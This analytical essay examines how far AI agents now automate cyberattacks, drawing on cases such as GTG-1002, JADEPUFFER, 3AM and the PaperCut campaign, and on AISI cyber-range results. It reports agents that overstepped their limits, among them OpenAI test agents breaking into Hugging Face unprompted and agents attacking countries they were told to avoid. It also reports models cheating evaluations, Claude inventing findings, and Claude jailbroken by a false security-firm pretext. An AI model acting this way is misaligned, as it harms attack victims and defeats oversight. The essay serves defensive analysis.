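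The remaining clues suggest an operator who was busy but not especially careful. According to Otto, the victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google believes the operators speak Russian because of comments in the code, which anyone could fake, and it named no group. One comment was an instruction to put access keys for "auto-exploitation" in a settings file rather than in a chat. This reads like advice from a coding assistant. If it is, a model may have written part of the system as well as run it. The comment also indicates that a person supplied the keys at the start. The script that removed rivals' tools suggests that some targets were so neglected that other criminals had already broken in.

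exploit_agent and JADEPUFFER's agent automate different parts of an attack. One turns a fresh patch into an exploit and launches it without help. The other started from an old flaw and carried on through theft, persistence and destruction, with a password from its operator. An attacker who combined the two would have something close to the whole lifecycle, and the open question would be how often it worked. No published case yet shows that combination.

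Criminals may also be working with weaker models than the best available. Sysdig has not said which model JADEPUFFER used, but according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*, researchers at Microsoft suspect it was an open-weight model. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without anyone telling them to. That incident, which Otto mentions alongside exploit_agent, suggests that an attack does not always need a person to choose the victim.

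## The case that attacks are automated in part, under human direction

On this view, a person picks the victim and makes the hard choices, and a model does the mechanical work, such as scanning networks, testing passwords and rewriting commands that fail. Proponents can accept that models are unreliable and that an agent has already run an attack with very little help, but they doubt that most attackers will want to work that way. They argue that the combination already works and needs only a few minutes of a criminal's attention, so removing the person would save almost nothing and put the proceeds at risk.

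### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented example of this division of labour is also the case that Bengio and colleagues called the closest to a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

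The operators built a framework that connected several copies of Claude to ordinary penetration-testing tools, and told Claude they worked for a security firm. An operator then entered a target and Claude began working, often on several targets at once. The times below come from two worked examples Anthropic published.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | almost nothing | chose and entered the targets |
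| Reconnaissance | listed services and likely weaknesses | started it |
| Exploiting a flaw | found the flaw, wrote and tested an exploit (1–4 hours) | reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Lateral movement | collected passwords, tested them and moved between systems | reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
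| Keeping records | wrote all of them | nothing |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary on its website, it put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The human approvals it lists come just before steps that are hard to undo: the first live attack, the first use of a stolen password, and the theft of data.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made data up, claiming passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If an agent inside the tile wholesaler's network wrongly reports that it has the password to the backup server, the group may plan that night's attack around a machine it can't open, and each failed login gives the IT department another chance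 to notice the intrusion.

Bengio and colleagues also list losing track of the operation as a weakness, but Claude did better on this one. It resumed work after interruptions over several days, helped by files where it recorded its findings and by a framework that tracked each attack's progress. A good scaffold apparently made up for much of that weakness, even with 2025 models.

There is some reason to doubt the 80–90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. Its summary first said thousands per second, but Anthropic corrected this the next day. People are very unlikely to have typed requests that fast. But Anthropic could see only what happened inside Claude, so it could not measure the hours people spent building the framework, checking passwords by hand or discussing targets. The figure also measures the amount of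 work, so ten thousand scans count for far more than one decision to break into a government agency, although the decision may matter more.

Anthropic's full report and its summary differ on who planned the attacks. According to the full report, the framework used Claude to divide a complex attack into small tasks for its sub-agents. According to the summary, the operators divided up the attacks, and MITRE follows that version in its ATT&CK entry for the campaign. If the operators planned each attack, Claude was more like a fast, tireless junior team member than an independent attacker.

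Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's report. Arete (2025), an incident-response firm, noted that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders search their own networks for the same intruder. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described scepticism among security specialists about the 80-90% figure. The division of labour is easier to believe than the exact figure, because Anthropic had its own product's logs and little to gain from reporting that the product invents things.

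### Telling a person from a model by the clock

The best example from 2026 is an attack on a group of British schools, which Marius Baciu described on 3 November in *Business Insights* (2026), the blog of the security company Bitdefender. Bitdefender attributes the attack to an affiliate of 3AM, a criminal group that leases its ransomware to others for a share of the proceeds. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the attack lasted from 10 to 19 September, and the attackers encrypted 37 of the 50 machines they reached.

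Bitdefender could not establish how the attackers got in. The attackers began with passwords stored on the schools' backup system, and over the next weekend tested which other machines they could control. On 14 September they created two administrator accounts and stole 40 financial files. On 19 September they joined three separately managed parts of the network and spread one account's access across all of them in about three hours. Most of this is ordinary ransomware practice. Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attackers used only legitimate tools.

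Bitdefender, which also had no access to the attackers' side, concluded from the timing of their commands that a person was choosing each next step and a model was handling the retries. On 13 September the attackers ran a command on another machine and ran it again, unchanged, 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds they sent it with one small change, and 47 seconds after that they abandoned the method and sent a complete rewrite for a different Windows tool. The next nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds apart, however large the change. Moving to a new task took minutes, and the simpler commands before the retries had arrived two to 16 minutes apart.

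A person can repeat a command in a few seconds but needs much longer to rewrite it for a different tool. Here the repetition and the rewrite took almost the same time. One would expect this if most of that time was spent on steps that don't depend on the size of the change, such as waiting for the command to finish and for a model to answer.

The 47-second rewrite is good evidence that a model wrote the retries. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (2026) also reports that one command tried to reach the backup software in a way that contradicted the manufacturer's documentation, a mistake that Bitdefender considers typical of a model writing from memory. The scripts labelled their own output and came in numbered revisions, which a careful person would also do, but few criminals are that careful. A criminal with prepared alternatives could also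 have sent a rewrite in 47 seconds, though a prepared script would be less likely to contain that mistake.

It is less clear whether the model ran the commands itself. Bitdefender describes an "agentic loop", a program that passes each result to a model and runs whatever comes back. But someone who copied each error message into a chatbot and pasted the answer into the victim's machine would also need about 40 to 100 seconds, whatever the length of the answer. JADEPUFFER's agent, by comparison, went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. The 3AM gaps fit an agent slowed by its connection and a person with a chatbot about equally well. If it was a person with a chatbot, they took part in every retry, and the attack was much less automated than Bitdefender thinks.

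The long gaps are even weaker evidence, because they could come from a person thinking or from an agent waiting for a large file to copy. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ITPro mentions a comparison with gaps from intruders known to be human, which would be the obvious test. The retries come from a single sequence of about a dozen. Still, the dates suggest that a person was involved. The attackers did their testing on a weekend, and 19 September was a Saturday, when few people at a school would be watching. An operator could have told an agent to wait until then, but someone would still have had to know why the timing mattered.

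Bitdefender considered the joining of the three networks the clearest example of the hybrid approach. The work is repetitive, and one wrong detail on either side makes it fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a human reads the error and fixes the problem in such work. But by Bitdefender's own account, the model read the errors during the retries on 13 September. The division of work between human and model may have changed from one task to the next, or Bitdefender may have been guessing in one of the two accounts. Commands and timestamps don't show whether a human or the model understood the errors.

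### Old methods, faster

One attacker planned, built and ran a mass credential theft in under six hours, with people involved mainly at the start. Mandiant, Google's incident-response division, investigated the theft in the second quarter of 2026. According to CyberInsider (2026), the attacker first broke into a company's cloud account, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to create a group of agents there. The attacks on other targets therefore came from that company's infrastructure.

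Help Net Security reports that the agents then managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, without manual intervention. A person made the first break-in and gave the instructions, but the theft itself was close to fully automated. Google said in the same September report that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines. According to CyberInsider, this meant that Google had not seen attackers automate the whole path from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting it. If so, the statement does not conflict with this campaign, which used known techniques.

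Many attackers don't need to build their own tools because they can use ARTEX or another open-source framework, and Google has seen several of these in real intrusions. Business Standard describes one of them, CAIRN, whose agents repeatedly observe a system, assess what they have learned, and choose and carry out a next step. Google saw attackers use CAIRN against American aerospace companies, according to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026). Between late August and early October 2026, another attacker used a modified version of PentAGI for reconnaissance and scanning across organisations in Asia, which covers only the opening stages of an attack. Attackers have used ARTEX, the subject of the FBI's November alert, against banks, governments, hospitals and others since at least August.

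OKdiario also cites the security company Kaspersky on attacks with CyberStrikeAI against schools and colleges in Africa and Latin America. The attackers needed two minutes to establish themselves and three to four days to take over the network. If the agents do the mechanical steps in minutes, human decisions could account for some of the remaining time, as could slow scans or waiting for an administrator to log in somewhere useful.

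These frameworks are good at fairly simple things. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google found that they all exploit uncomplicated flaws, have a model write single-use attack code, and adjust according to the result. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, similarly said that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". GTG-1002, though state-backed, also relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

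Hultquist's point explains why people can do so much less of the work without the attacks becoming clever. When the method is old, the operator has few technical decisions to make, because other people made them years ago and published the results. For the same reason, the tile wholesaler's most useful defence is still to update the server, though it now has less time to do so.

### What a person is worth to an attacker

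Bitdefender said the hybrid approach in the 3AM attack "makes economic sense for attackers" and required no skill or spending beyond what they already had. It expects such attacks to become more common in 2027. Martin Zugec, who helped with the study, says in Cybernews' *Interview with Martin Zugec, Bitdefender's Technical Solutions Director* that most attackers now behave like businesses, choosing targets by return on effort and reusing whatever works.

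A rough calculation shows when this reasoning holds. Let *V* be what the attacker expects to earn from a successful attack, *p* the amount by which a person's checks raise the chance of success, and *c* the cost of that person's time. Keeping the person pays when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. Suppose the checks take an hour and raise the chance of success by five percentage points. If the group hopes for $200,000 from the tile wholesaler, the hour is worth $10,000 to it. If the target is a small website whose stolen login sells for $10, the same checks are worth 50 cents. (All of these figures are invented.)

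So we should expect people to drop out of cheap attacks on many targets first and expensive attacks on a few last. The cases loosely fit this pattern. The six-hour campaign gathered thousands of credentials with little supervision, and exploit_agent attacked ordinary websites without human involvement, while people stayed involved in the attacks on schools and government agencies. JADEPUFFER is an exception, because its operator left an attack on a company's production database largely unattended. The agent lost the key that the victim would have been paying for, a mistake that even a brief look at its plan might have caught.

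The value of *p* also depends on who does the checking. According to the FBI's statement in ETV Bharat, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Such a person can approve an agent's plan but can hardly tell whether it is a good one, so the approval adds little. Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. So the person worth keeping is one who knows how to direct agents, even if they aren't a good hacker.

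Waiting for human decisions can also slow an attack. In September, Hultquist told ITPro that criminals would "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". In the GTG-1002 examples, the operator took a few minutes to review hours of work by Claude, so an attentive operator hardly delayed the attack. But thirty targets with four to six decisions each would mean up to 180 decisions, and any that come up while the operator sleeps would wait until morning. That delay could give the wholesaler's two IT people time to find the intruder before a ransom note appears.

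### A limit of the models or a choice by the attackers?

Better models will remove people from attacks if attackers keep them involved because models fail, but may change little if attackers want control. There is evidence of both reasons in GTG-1002. Its operators had to check Claude's claims because many were false. They also reserved the decisions about which systems to break into and what to take, though Anthropic doesn't suggest that Claude was unable to continue without their answers. Breaking into a foreign government agency is partly a political decision, which a state's spies would probably want to make themselves even if the model made no mistakes.

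Removing a human approval step requires no technical progress. GTG-1002's operators could have set their framework to treat every request as approved, and they would have lost only the chance to refuse. By late 2026, some attackers were evidently willing to give up that chance. This suggests that attackers had come to need a person less for carrying out an attack and more for making money from it.

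The human share of the work also seems to have fallen as models improved. Anthropic contrasts GTG-1002 with an extortion operation it found in June 2025, about three months earlier, in which people still directed the work throughout. The change fits a limit in the models' abilities better than a fixed preference among attackers for human control, but the two operations had different operators with different aims, and two cases are too few to establish a trend. Securin, a security vendor, found in its 2025 ransomware report that AI was speeding up attacks without fully automating them, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*. The finding is based on thousands of victims of 117 groups, but it describes what attackers did, not why, and it predates all the 2026 cases.

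The two explanations are also hard to separate, because an attacker's choice depends partly on the models' limits. The more often a model invents a password or loses a key, the more a person's checks are worth. As models make fewer such mistakes, *p* falls, and keeping a person involved is profitable only for increasingly valuable victims. The 3AM attackers may have made this calculation, or they may simply have used a chatbot by hand without considering how much to automate.

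According to OKdiario, Google expected agents to attack almost without human involvement within one to three months of its November report, and fully autonomous attacks to follow in the first half of 2027. Bitdefender expected more hybrid attacks in 2027. Both could be right, because criminals who steal logins by the thousand could stop supervising their attacks while ransomware gangs keep a person at the keyboard for victims who can pay.

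## Do errors add up over a long attack?

How much human checking helps an attacker depends on how far an agent would get without it. The unreliability view and the view that end-to-end automation has already happened differ most on this point. Simple arithmetic seems to favour the unreliability view, but JADEPUFFER's agent repaired a failed login in 31 seconds, which suggests that an error need not end an attack.

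### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacker gets only one try at each. The attack succeeds only if every step does. If the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others, the probabilities multiply, so two steps both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete only about 19% of 32-step attacks (0.95 to the power 32). At 90% per step it would complete about 3%, and at 99% about 72%. To complete nine attacks in ten, it would have to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

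The same arithmetic makes progress look sudden. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 95% completes almost six times as many attacks, though few people would notice the improvement in everyday use.

### A 32-step attack

The number 32 comes from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced AI models. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network but, according to The Decoder, no login credentials. It has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

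In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

Running the chain calculation backwards implies that a model that completes 30% of 32-step attacks gets about 96.3% of its steps right, and one that completes 60% gets about 98.4% right. So a gain of about two percentage points per step was enough to double the completion rate. That gain cut errors by more than half, from about 3.7% of steps to 1.6%.

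These per-step rates are rough, partly because they come from only ten attempts per version. The 95% confidence intervals for the true completion rates are about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five.

The rates also depend on what counts as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones, and the two versions succeed at about 87% and 94% of them. A rate of 87% per milestone sounds much worse than 96.3% per step, but both describe the same behaviour.

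A more serious problem is that the steps are not equally hard. If they were, a model that finishes 30% of its attempts would complete about 18 steps on average, because most of its failures would come early. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three complete runs account for 96 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged almost 18 each, compared with about 12 if the steps were equally hard. Probably the early steps were easy for it and a few hard later steps stopped most of the failed runs.

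In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the records whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not keep up the planning that a long attack requires. An attacker can make up for one missing skill by doing that step or supplying a tool for it, then letting the agent carry on, but would have to watch the agent throughout if it loses track of the whole attack.

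Undetected cheating could also make the completion rates too high. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a weakness in the test has not shown that it can carry out the attack.

### What another try is worth

The chain calculation gives the attacker one try at each step, but most steps allow several. A program that crashes can be rewritten, and a search that finds nothing can be run again with different terms. A step that works 44% of the time, a figure from research on propagation, fails three times in a row about 18% of the time (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56). It therefore succeeds within three tries about 82% of the time, and within five tries about 94% of the time. The table extends this to a chain of 32 steps, assuming that each try is independent of earlier ones.

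| Tries allowed at each step | One 44% step succeeds | All 32 steps succeed, at 44% each | All 32 steps succeed, at 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | about 4 in a trillion | 19% |
| 2 | 69% | about 6 in a million | 92% |
| 3 | 82% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 91% | over 99.9% |

If an agent succeeds on 95% of its tries, one extra try at each step raises its chance of completing the attack from 19% to 92%. Even an agent that fails on most of its tries completes the attack nine times in ten if it gets ten tries at each step. On these figures, errors hardly add up when the agent can retry failed steps.

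Real retries help less than this, partly because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose a step works 88% of the time on half of all networks and never works on the other half, because the model misunderstands some software those networks use. The average success rate is 44%. Five independent tries would raise it to 94%, but five tries by this model raise it only to 50%, and a hundred would do no better. A different model or a person who knows the software might help.

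Retries can also help more than the table shows, because an agent that reads the error message, as JADEPUFFER's did, has a better chance on its second try than on its first. Neither effect has been reliably measured, and both probably vary a good deal from step to step.

Some errors can't be undone by retrying. An agent attacking the tile wholesaler might crash the old server it came in through, or lock the clerk's account with too many wrong passwords. Let *s* be the chance that a try succeeds and *f* the chance that it fails in a way that ends the attack. Any other result lets the agent try again. If it can retry without limit, those results drop out of the calculation, and the step eventually succeeds with probability *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*).

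With *s* at 44% and *f* at 1%, the agent has a 97.8% chance of getting through each step, and about a 49% chance of getting through all 32. If *f* were zero, the agent would always finish eventually, even with a low *s*. So only fatal errors add up over a long attack, and an agent that constantly fails in harmless ways may do better than a careful one that sometimes makes a mistake it can't undo.

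Retries also give defenders on a monitored network more chances to notice the attack. Over 32 steps, an agent that retries each step until it works will fail about 41 times on average if each attempt has a 44% chance of success, but fewer than twice if that chance is 95%.

None of this hurts a model's results on The Last Ones, which has no active defenders. AISI pointed out that models there face no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. The results therefore give a fair idea of how often models get through when mistakes have few consequences, but almost no idea of how often they make a mistake that would end an attack. The models were also still getting further as AISI raised their limits towards 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected more gains beyond that. If one mistake usually ended a run, a higher limit would do little for a model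 that had already made one. At least some of the failed attempts probably needed more tokens.

### Longer tasks at the same reliability

AISI also measures this limit without counting steps. It gives models self-contained hacking tasks and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the limit was 16 minutes.

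In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task that models can handle was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Doubling every 8 months nearly triples the length in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months increases it almost sixfold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

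Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Part of the difficulty was that the test had too few hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to allow comparison with older models. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

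These results are hard to reconcile with errors that build up steadily over time. A model that made mistakes at a constant rate per hour of expert work and finished a 20-hour attack 60% of the time should finish an eight-hour task about 82% of the time. Mythos Preview did not fail any of the six tasks. The need to work across many machines, or a few awkward steps, may make the 32-step network difficult more than its length does. Six tasks are a small sample, though, and AISI said its tasks were too short to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

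As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of this trend, so no measured doubling time includes that autumn's models.

### A network with no planted route

Those models did take a harder test, on a range called Zero Energy that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI published the results on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range had no weak route deliberately left for models to find, unlike The Last Ones. Its security controls were also stronger. AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design.

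According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only an objective, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although by July it had posted the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

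The models presumably made many wrong guesses during the attack, but they still finished because a wrong guess on this network used up little more than time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. In that time, AISI says, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. People who work this way are wrong much of the time. If the models had had only one try at each of 32 equal steps, they would have needed to get about 99% of the steps right to finish 74% of the time, which is roughly the lowest true completion rate compatible with twelve successes out of twelve.

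Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 individual hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run of Zero Energy, but the two tests differ in difficulty, which may fully explain the gap. An intruder also needs only one way into a network and can abandon routes that prove too hard, which neither the challenges nor the chain calculation allows for. If a network has three independent routes and an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each, it gets in 88% of the time.

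The twelve-out-of-twelve result has several caveats. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying they had in effect begun from "a position of assumed compromise". The error may have removed some of the hardest steps. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the simulated company was small, with no cloud systems and no real users.

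The most important omission for compounding errors is that nobody was defending the network. Its machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. In the formula above, Zero Energy is strong evidence that *s* is now high enough, given plenty of tries, but *f* on a defended network is still almost unknown. The median run also took 15 hours, which gives real defenders a good deal of time to respond if they are looking.

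AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent might improve them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). By then AISI had raised its forecasts several times in one year, and it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

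The NCSC was more careful. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reported that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The tile wholesaler's outdated server would make it a good candidate.

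## Reconnaissance, entry and writing the code

Few mistakes early in an attack will end it. If an agent sends a faulty exploit to the tile wholesaler's login server, the server will most likely ignore it, and the attempt will blend in with the other hostile requests that any machine on the internet receives. The agent can try again or move on to another company. In the chain calculation, *f*, the chance of a failure that ends the attack, stays close to zero until the attacker is inside.

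An attacker can also tell quickly whether an exploit works, because a working one gives them control of the machine. Anyone can download much of the software that companies run, so an attacker can test many exploits at once on private copies without anyone seeing the failures. There is plenty to learn from as well, since software makers publish advisories about the flaws they fix and researchers publish analyses and sample exploits. In May 2026 Google reported that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Google thought the group could hardly have built such a collection of exploits without AI.

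Errors matter just as little in reconnaissance. Google saw attackers ask models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which helps them write more convincing fraudulent emails. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, attackers have had to deal with details that models made up, and even with targets that do not exist. Scanning a nonexistent target wastes little of their effort.

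### Three hundred servers with one flaw each

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested entry separately from the other stages. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, collected 30 flaws, published between 2015 and 2025, that let an outsider run code on a server. They set up ten servers with each flaw, 300 in all. Five of each ten also ran one secure program, and the other five ran three. The AI agent had scanning tools and Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits, but no web access. It started with only the target's network address and had about 40 minutes or 40 steps to gain control.

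Each of 19 models had three tries at every server, and one success counted as a break-in. Gemini 3 Pro did best, breaking into 69.3% of the servers with one secure program and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from September 2024, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%. Adding programs lowered the average across all 19 models only from about 39% to about 36%.

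Success rates correlated strongly with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models (0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server, where 1 is a perfect correlation). So a model probably gets better at breaking in as its general ability improves, even if its developer never trains it to hack.

Luo and colleagues traced 46% of the failures to tools that lacked what the agent needed and 42% to misuse of the tools. Metasploit had no exploit for some of the flaws. Misuse included scanning only part of a server and missing the vulnerable program, or searching the exploit collection too narrowly to find anything. Some models kept adjusting the wrong exploit instead of trying another. Luo and colleagues concluded that tools and their use, not reasoning, mainly limit the leading models. That explains the 46% well, and an attacker could fix much of it by downloading more exploits. The explanation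 is less convincing for the 42%, because sticking with the wrong exploit looks a lot like poor reasoning.

The best-of-three rule makes it hard to tell from the top score how often a single try succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro's single-try success rate was about 33% if every server was equally hard for it, and 69% if it always succeeded on some servers and always failed on the others. Every server had a published flaw, so the test mostly measured how well models use known weaknesses. The scores may still understate what AI can do, because none of the models was newer than December 2025 and the researchers deliberately kept the scaffold plain.

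A model's age may matter little. In one success, Gemini 3 Pro broke in through a flaw in Langflow, the program JADEPUFFER's agent also used to get in, although the flaw became public three months after the model's training data ended. Metasploit already contained the exploit, so the model only had to find it.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested consistency more directly by running four older models against an identical decoy server 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 4 fully exploited the decoy in 61 runs, and a capacity shortage at Anthropic cut short the other 39. An attacker would count those 39 as failures, though they had nothing to do with the model's skill. The weakest model succeeded in 25 runs and most often failed by stopping too early. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 took full control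 of the target machine in all 37 runs where it started work, and failed only at later steps.

### From patch to attack in four hours

Google argues that AI helps attackers more with flaws a software maker has just fixed than with zero-days, which are flaws the maker has not yet found or fixed. For a fixed flaw, the model has a limited amount to read, mainly the old code, the new code and the notes on what changed. Google published no timings for exploit_agent, which works this way. The best timings come from a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing.

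PaperCut's maker warned on 27 August 2026 that attackers were exploiting an unknown flaw, later found to be two, and released emergency patches the next day. Within a day of the disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used AI models to build working exploits, according to Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026). Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations it tracks ran versions that had no patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026).

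On 31 August another attacker joined in, and GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the work almost minute by minute. The attacker started with an empty workspace, downloaded the advisory and both versions of the software, and compared the two versions. Some agents then developed exploits while others compiled lists of targets, and the attacker built a small test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and eight fake users. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker compromised the first real victim, in Australia. About two hours later the attacker had domain administrator rights there, which give control of the whole network.

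The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents, running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex scaffold, broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end, the attacker had compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

| How far the attacker got | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collecting login credentials | 280 | 64% |
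| Collecting secrets of the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Controlling the whole network | 12 | 3% |

The last row is not a success rate for the later stages, because the attacker did not follow up on every victim immediately. When the agents did gain control of a network, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes. Still, the step in the first row was by far the easiest.

It is unclear how much time AI saved over the four hours. Other attackers had already found the flaws, and this one also searched for public exploits and used well-known hacking tools. Nobody has timed a skilled person doing the same job without a model. A person was also involved, since the software stopped after 80 minutes to ask for permission to continue. The agents also made mistakes, breaking into 20 systems in eight of the 28 countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

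Other cases suggest a similar pace. According to Hindustan Times, the FBI said some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In May, India's cybersecurity agency asked organisations to fix actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible, a deadline the tile wholesaler's two IT people would struggle to meet even on a weekday.

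Google's broader statistics are weaker evidence of speed. Google found that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, but a count of exploits does not measure how soon each one followed its patch. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, which would raise the number of disclosures even if attackers' abilities did not change. Attacks through zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, so August accounts for most of the increase.

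### Hundreds of exploits that did not work

Attackers had more trouble exploiting the two PHP flaws patched on 21 October. A researcher at the security firm Calif had found them in August using GPT-5.6 Sol, in an OpenAI programme that pairs models with expert human reviewers, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*. Hundreds of broken exploits followed the patches, and AI had probably written most of them.

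They failed partly because of the flaws themselves. To take control of a server through them, an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP it runs, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. An exploit that works on the machine it was written on may therefore fail on another. The PaperCut flaws let an attacker get past the login and change settings, which is probably why one exploit worked on hundreds of servers.

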